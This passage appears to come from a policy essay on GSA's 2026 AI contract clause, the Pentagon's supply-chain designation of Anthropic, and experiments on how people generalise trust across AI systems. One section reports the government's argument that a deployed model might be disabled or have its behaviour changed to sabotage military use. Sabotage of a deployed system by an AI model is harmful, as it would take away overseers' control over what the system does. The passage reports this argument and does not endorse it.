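
GSA published a draft clause for AI contracts on 6 March, the same week the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a risk. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that GSA planned to add the clause to all existing schedule contracts as well as new ones, after a comment period of only two weeks. GSA later extended that period to 3 April.

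Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the contractor would grant an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The system could not refuse a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company that made the model, and the clause would override any company's conflicting terms. Together, these terms would have let an agency that had bought a chatbot to summarise letters use it to build profiles of the people who wrote them, as long as this was lawful, even if the maker's policy forbade profiling.

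Two qualifications made the March draft less absolute. First, the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A company would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its policy, but apparently not undo a reluctance that the model had learned in training. That distinction would have been hard to apply, because companies train models to refuse partly to enforce their policies. Second, the military wording was a default, and a company could get different licence terms for a particular order if the agency agreed.

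The clause would also have bound companies that had never dealt with the government. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and runs it on another company's model. The firm would have to be responsible for the model maker's compliance, even though it uses the model under standard online terms it can't negotiate. If those terms forbade a lawful use that the department wanted, the firm would have promised something it couldn't deliver.

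### Three versions compared

GSA published a new draft on 17 June and issued the final clause at the end of September, with effect from 19 October.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All those for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Those in which a large language model processes government data, unless its role is incidental or it is part of a common product such as a word processor | Those for systems in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
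| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the particular contract or order | No reported change from June |
| Refusals based on company policy | Forbidden | Ban on refusals removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Conflicting company terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails, including over terms that users accept by clicking |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must make the most of American models | Some foreign-control rules no longer pass down to suppliers of fully open models |
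| Political content | Must be neutral and avoid "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Must be neutral, with no mention of diversity | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension by the government | Until performance problems are fixed | Until performance problems are fixed | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for breach | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped, and only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

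The June draft made the largest change to the licence. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new text, under which the licence is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The text also restricts the government to the product's commercially available features. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA had also dropped the ban on refusals.

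The June limit on the licence probably survived into the final clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists changes made after June to definitions, liability, open models and suspension, but none to the licence. A return to the March wording would have been the most important change, so the list would probably have included it. Experts were also mostly relieved, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final terms a significant improvement on the drafts.

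The final clause keeps the provision on conflicting terms and states it more bluntly. The provision prevails over a contractor's policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also from Wiley. But overriding a company's terms matters less when the licence is narrow. Under the March draft, any usage policy that forbade something lawful conflicted with the clause. If the licence covers only the work described in an order, a ban on mass surveillance conflicts with the clause only when the order is for mass surveillance. A company can read the order and decline to sell, so its power to set limits lies mainly in what it agrees to at the start. A model maker whose product reaches an agency through a reseller may have less of that power.

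The government can now suspend use of a model at any time, without first finding a performance problem. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails. This duty has been in the clause since March. So GSA wanted to know if a company loosened its safeguards, even when its first draft would have stopped the company from relying on its own policies to refuse a request.

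### Who objected to the draft clause

In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, Kramarczyk and Robbins list the March licence among several complaints, alongside the draft's broad scope and its ban on foreign components, which extended to open-source data and research. Companies that build on freely available models would have struggled to find any product without a foreign contribution.

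The June draft addressed the complaint about the licence but not all the others. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the protection of contractors' intellectual property. It asked for a phased introduction and objected that makers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not meet the duties passed down to them. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft and Nvidia also had serious objections.

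Civil liberties groups focused on the rules about political content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, EPIC, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology wrote jointly against the "unbiased AI principles", which came from a July 2025 executive order. They feared that officials would use the principles to pressure companies over politics. The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, found unclear and somewhat alarming.

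The published objections to the licence were mostly commercial. Contractors worried about ownership of their products, open-ended obligations and making promises on behalf of their suppliers. Those concerns apply equally to a tool that sorts tax forms, so companies that had no dispute with the Pentagon also had a reason to resist its wording in civilian contracts.

### Two courts, two results

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts in March. One law, section 3252 of the military code, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. Challenges under the second law go directly to the DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

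The government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's lines. It also argued that refusing a contract term is conduct rather than constitutionally protected speech. Anthropic replied that it could not alter or shut off a model once the military had installed it on a classified network, and that the government was punishing it for stating its views in public.

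On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco sided with Anthropic in a preliminary order. She found that the company was likely to prove that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She also found that the government had probably denied Anthropic fair notice and a chance to respond, and had stretched a law against sabotage to cover a supplier that openly disagreed about terms. She noted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, but that the government's measures went far beyond that. On 27 August she ruled against the government again.

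The DC Circuit was more receptive to the military's case. In April it declined to suspend the designation, giving less weight to a limited financial harm to one company than to the problem of having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the result to a broad reading of the 2018 Act. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

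The government had a serious argument in both courts. A supplier that reserves the right to judge particular missions is a problem for a commander, and judges have good reason to defer to the military on what it buys in wartime. But Anthropic had announced its limits in advance, which is almost the opposite of sabotage. Trump had also given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage. The difference in wording between "an adversary" and "any person" may help explain how the government lost under one law and won under the other.

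*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. A company that makes aircraft parts might then remove Claude from its accounts department too, because one tool is easier to manage than two. In that case, caution would spread a restriction from military work to ordinary office work without any rule requiring it.

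### Civilian agencies keep buying

GSA removed Anthropic from its schedule at the end of February. Lin's March order also blocked the president's instruction to civilian agencies, and purchases resumed. In September, Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer of Claude to agencies until the end of October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

On 27 October, a month after the DC Circuit's ruling, GSA and Anthropic announced a larger agreement. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), state, local, tribal and territorial governments are also eligible. The company reports that about 500 American government organisations use Claude, and that use by federal civilian agencies has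 grown about twentyfold in a year. It estimates that the discounts will save the government $1 billion, which implies that agencies would pay $1.5 billion for usage with a list price of $2.5 billion. Heavy users will probably pay more than they did under the $1 offer.

The government was therefore defending its exclusion of Anthropic from military supply chains while offering the company's products to every civilian department. A court had to lift the president's instruction before civilian officials could depart from the Pentagon's position, but Lin's order did not require GSA to negotiate a bigger deal.

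### How far the military wording spread

The Pentagon's memo almost certainly came before GSA's draft. The draft is marked February 2026, and the law firms date its release to 6 March, except for Wiley, whose June alert says January. The draft cites civilian sources, such as the executive order on unbiased AI and guidance from the White House budget office, but not the memo. Similar wording was also already in use in civilian administration, since federal rules on sensitive but unclassified information used "lawful Government purpose".

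The strongest sign of copying is the ban on refusals. Both the memo and the draft treat a company's usage policy as an obstacle to lawful government work, and ordinary software licences have no equivalent provision. Lawyers saw the connection at the time. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* introduces the draft by discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the draft as part of a broader administration effort to influence AI through contracts. This also suggests a common cause, since the defence secretary and GSA answered to the same president and may have been carrying out one policy.

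OpenAI and Google had obtained at least a statement of limits on surveillance and weapons in their military contracts. The March draft for civilian agencies included the permission for any lawful use but no such limits. The limit on surveillance matters at least as much in civilian agencies. Immigration agencies, which belong to a civilian department, have bought phone location data from commercial brokers, the kind of purchase Amodei had warned about.

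The permission lasted about three months as a proposal and, if the June licence survived, never took effect in civilian contracts. This was probably mainly because contractors objected, since GSA invited comments twice and narrowed the provisions they had attacked. The Pentagon's negotiations were not open to public comment, and most large AI companies wanted the work. Timing may also have helped, because GSA was rewriting its draft after Lin had found that the government had probably acted unlawfully toward the company whose limits started the dispute. The power to override company terms survived. GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, which stays in force until the agency withdraws it or writes a formal rule. Writing that rule will include another round of public comment, and the licence could change again then.

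## Experiments on whether judgments of one AI carry over to others

Even the detailed record of GSA's contract clause is not enough to establish whether officials copied the Pentagon's wording. Experiments can separate causes that occur together in real life. If researchers randomly choose who reads about a failing system, or who works under one, any later difference between the groups is due to that exposure or to chance.

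### When one government algorithm fails

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on what people conclude about one computer system when another fails. They preregistered all 13, setting out their plans before collecting the data.

One study used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. An algorithm had cut her state-funded home care from 56 hours a week to 32. The researchers gave 205 online workers a news article about the case, but in half the copies they replaced the algorithm with a person. Readers of the original then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Readers of the altered version rated a person doing the same job in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

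That gap is about a third of the typical spread in people's answers (d = 0.36). If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would be more pessimistic about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the version made no difference. Longoni and colleagues call the effect algorithmic transference and found it in other benefit programmes too.

| Study | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
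|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud checks, 202 people with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, no further information | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note on how much the systems or staff differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Their explanation comes from social psychology, where researchers have long found that people see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various officials (average 5.34 out of 7) and algorithms (1.86). In another study, participants rated algorithms as more alike (5.60) than people doing the same work (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But participants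 rated similarity after predicting the second failure, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

The last row of the table is better evidence because the researchers changed how alike the systems seemed. Some participants read a note saying that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. Among them, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically reliable. If participants had merely disliked algorithms, or held them to a higher standard, the note shouldn't have mattered. But the researchers came close to telling people what to answer, since the note said outright that it would be hard to put these algorithms in one group.

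People with a technology background showed the same gap as everyone else, and so did those who scored well on a 16-question quiz about AI. The gap did depend on how comfortable people were with new technology, and those who were fairly comfortable showed no reliable gap.

A promise of human oversight removed the effect. When participants read that a second state's algorithm would only assist a person who made the final decision, they rated its chance of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person alone. In other experiments, human reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes, so oversight may reassure the public without catching many errors.

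Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the results don't show what people would have expected of the second algorithm if they had read nothing. Some of the difference may come from distrust they already felt. Longoni and colleagues reduced this problem in several studies by telling all participants that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong anyway.

Longoni and colleagues point out that government systems come from many contractors and in-house teams, so a failure in Michigan is weak evidence about a system in Arkansas. But generalising is not always a mistake, because the systems are sometimes the same. Many states bought COMPAS, and hundreds of products now run on a few companies' language models. In such cases, someone who distrusts a second product because the first one failed may be right.

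The distrust affects what people say they would do. Parents who read about an algorithm's failure were about one point less willing, on a seven-point scale, to apply for family benefits than parents who read about a person's failure. In a study of software meant to prevent child abuse, trust averaged 2.52 for a police department that used an algorithm and 4.02 for one that used a person.

If people carry this suspicion from one use to the next, it could help safeguards spread, because a scandal in one agency would give voters a reason to restrict AI in others. But every system in these studies was public, and the second usually did the same job as the first. Longoni and colleagues thought that people might judge chatbots and automated customer service by each other's failures in the same way, but left that for future research.

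### When an AI behaves badly

Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis tested whether moral judgments also spread, in two preregistered experiments published as *The AI Double Standard*. In the first, with 720 participants, an assistant's immoral act made participants think worse of both that assistant and its whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants. The effect was about as large for human assistants as for chatbots, which doesn't fit the idea that AI systems are special in this respect.

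In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. The bad act lowered opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general. A name seems to be enough for people to see a human as an individual, but not an AI. The two experiments suggest that the extra suspicion of AI exists but depends on how the researchers describe the culprit.

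Longoni and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and punished a company less for an algorithm's mistake. A company whose software fails might therefore receive little blame while people become suspicious of its competitors' software. In one of their own studies, participants generalised less from one brand's failure to another brand (4.21) than from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm (5.14).

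### Judging an AI as if it were a person

People also generalise from one task to another when they judge a single AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people do this through "human projection", assuming that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. This works well for judging people, since a student who fails an easy sum will probably fail a hard one, but it can mislead when people apply it to a chatbot.

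They tested it with 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from an international school exam. ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, answered 82% correctly, and the average human 67%. The chatbot's mistakes had almost no relation to how difficult people found the questions. Participants still expected it to do worse on questions that people found hard, though this expectation was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. They lowered their expectations more after learning that it had failed an easy question than after learning that it had failed a hard one.

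To see whether experience would correct this, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people hand 60 questions, one at a time, to either an AI or a human. The questions came in two colours:

| Questions | Human success rate | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

Participants saw the result each time and then chose who should answer ten more questions of each colour. The best choice, humans for blue and AI for green, would yield about 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using AI for everything. When the AI had a name and a chatbot's typing effect, 34% of participants gave it all the questions and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented the same AI as an anonymous black box, those figures were 15% and 73%. Presenting the AI as human-like thus encouraged people to generalize from its success on green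 questions to blue ones, where humans did better.

Dreyfuss and Raux then ran an experiment with current and expectant parents. They picked pairs of answers from conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless. One was a mistake a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. The other was a stranger mistake, further off the point. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Later, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey, but each group had about 450 people, so these figures represent roughly six and fifteen users.

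The same habit may have misled Steven Schwartz in *Mata v. Avianca*. A person who can write fluent legal prose nearly always knows that the cases they cite must be real, so fluency is good evidence of basic care in a lawyer, but it wasn't in a chatbot in 2023.

However, people don't carry a judgment of an AI over to every task. Dreyfuss and Raux discuss a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues in which people used a language model's performance in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. If that holds more widely, a phone that recognises its owner may make people trust a camera to recognise a suspect, but is unlikely to make them trust an algorithm that sets bail.

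### From an online job to parole and policing

A field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, tested whether an everyday encounter with AI changes views about its use by the state, a question none of these researchers asked. In February 2023 the experimenters asked American workers how much they supported letting algorithms, in place of officials, decide matters such as parole, police patrols, visas and food stamps.

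The researchers then offered the workers a follow-up job in two versions. One paid $3 and supposedly needed people who were good at seeing the bigger picture, while the other paid $1. Three days later, each worker learned which version they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen them for it. The researchers had actually assigned both the version and the stated decision-maker at random, and everyone did the same work, rating the tone of eight expert comments. Some workers read comments that were mostly hopeful about AI, some read mostly gloomy ones, and the rest read about fashion. Four to seven days later, 1,502 of the workers answered the policy questions again in a survey that seemed to come from a different employer.

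Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to participants' views. The estimated effect ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, compared with about 0.044 on the same scale for reading hopeful comments about AI. The top of the margin of error around the larger estimate is about 0.025. It didn't matter whether the algorithm had given them the job they wanted.

Almost three-quarters of the workers with an algorithmic boss remembered it days later. On average, they were less satisfied and put in less effort than workers who thought a person had chosen them. One complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally". But they did not connect this experience with the use of algorithms in parole decisions.

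Information changed people's minds, including those of people who had initially held the opposite view. Workers who read hopeful comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read gloomy ones were 8 points less likely. Views changed least, and hardly at all, on the highest-stakes uses, parole and restraining orders, which were among those people had opposed most strongly from the start.

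This is the most direct experimental test of upward spread described here, and its result goes against the normalisation account. However, the workers had only one short encounter, while people unlock their phones for years. They were also used to online platforms, which may have made an algorithmic boss less novel to them. The comments about AI seem to reflect news coverage more than habit, though a proponent of upward spread could say that most people learn of precedents through the news.

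None of these experiments tested the other direction, from a high-stakes use to an ordinary one. Researchers could do this by showing people a regulator-approved medical or police system and then asking about a similar one in a shop or an office. Comparing the results with those from the reverse order would show in which direction judgments carry over more strongly.

### The same AI in different hands

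If people applied a single opinion of AI everywhere, mentioning AI should affect their trust in every institution about equally. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested this with 18,758 responses to one-question surveys between July 2020 and April 2021. Each respondent rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what was best for society. Some questions added that the institution used AI.

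AI's effect on trust depended on who was using it. Trust in police precincts was 4.53 without the mention of AI and 3.73 with it. Mindfulness training, which Collins and Jones included for comparison, lowered trust in the police by only 0.03 points. With AI, trust fell by 0.42 points for companies and by less for hospitals, but rose slightly for government agencies, perhaps because it was already so low. The drop for the police may also partly reflect timing, since the survey began weeks after the murder of George Floyd, when Americans were arguing about the police in particular.

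*Invasive Yet Inevitable?*, a US survey of 1,587 people, found a similar pattern for face recognition, DNA collection and related tools. Respondents were more comfortable with officials and airlines using invasive technology for safety than with companies or non-profits using it for research. The question changed both the user and the purpose, which Nissenbaum counts as parts of the setting, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

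### Does common mean acceptable?

The normalisation argument rests partly on psychology. Hartzog and colleagues, discussing Apple's Face ID in *Privacy Nicks*, say only that getting used to verification "might psychologically predispose people" to accept identification. They support this with studies linking familiarity with a technology to its use and acceptance, including one on why people adopt smartphones and keep using them. These associations concern attitudes to a technology people already know, and don't show that comfort with it leads to comfort with a more invasive one.

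Rhee and Selinger rely on moral psychology research on how people move from "this is common" to "this is all right". In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked separate groups for the average, the ideal and the normal amount of 20 things. For daily television watching, the average answers were four hours for the average person, about 2.3 hours for the ideal and three hours for the normal amount. For 14 of the 20 items, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, and the average counted for about twice as much as the ideal in judgments of what was normal.

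Bear and Knobe then tested cause and effect with a made-up hunting tool, the "stagnar". Participants saw 100 stagnars for a second each, with a grade for how well each one worked for hunting. Changing either the usual length or the best length changed the length that participants later called normal.

These results support half of the normalisation argument. If cameras become more common, people will probably call more cameras normal. But their view of the ideal number also affects their judgment, so people who think there should be few cameras won't simply adopt the new average. People can also call something normal without approving of it. None of the items was about surveillance. The nearest was how often people check their phones each day, for which participants guessed an average of 45, an ideal of 13 and a normal number of 37.

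Nine experiments published in 2018 by the psychologist Björn Lindström and colleagues came closer to measuring approval. Participants watched other people behave generously or selfishly in groups, and judged both kinds of behaviour as more moral and less deserving of punishment when they were common. This is good evidence that frequency can affect moral judgment, but sharing money with strangers isn't much like being filmed by the police, partly because people can see selfishness but may never notice a camera.

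Evidence about surveillance itself is more limited. In the Helsinki Privacy Experiment, Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in ten volunteers' homes for six months and logged their computer and phone use. They reported in 2012 that people can gradually get used to surveillance even when they oppose it. This is evidence of normalisation in real homes, but the study had no comparison group, and the volunteers had agreed to the cameras in advance. Getting used to a university's cameras at home is also very different from wanting the police to have cameras.

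### Members of the public and officials

Nearly all the participants were ordinary people answering for themselves, and most answered within minutes. The Mechanical Turk researchers waited at most a week. In the case histories, officials, judges and buyers made the decisions, often over years, and could consult files and lawyers. Some precedents spread there without anyone having to feel differently about AI. ICE's privacy office reused an assessment written for airports because the paperwork already existed, and the second eye-test maker could name the first in its FDA application.

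Public opinion can still matter when officials answer to it. After protests, San Francisco's supervisors withdrew permission for lethal police robots within a week of approving it. But an experiment on attitudes can't show how strong public opinion must be before a council or agency acts. GSA rewrote its contract clause mainly because contractors complained, and few members of the public had probably heard of the clause.

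Researchers could give procurement staff or judges a proposal for a new AI system and tell a random half that another agency had already approved a similar one. This would test whether Volokh's is-ought heuristic, the habit of treating existing rules as right, affects officials whose decisions others later cite.

Most of these experiments also predate the everyday use of chatbots. Longoni and colleagues published their studies in 2022, and only 15% of the Mechanical Turk workers had heard of ChatGPT in any detail when they answered. More than a billion people now use AI. Someone who has compared several chatbots may no longer think all AI systems are alike, which would weaken algorithmic transference. Or they may have learned that many products share the same few models, which would give them better reason to generalise than the participants had.
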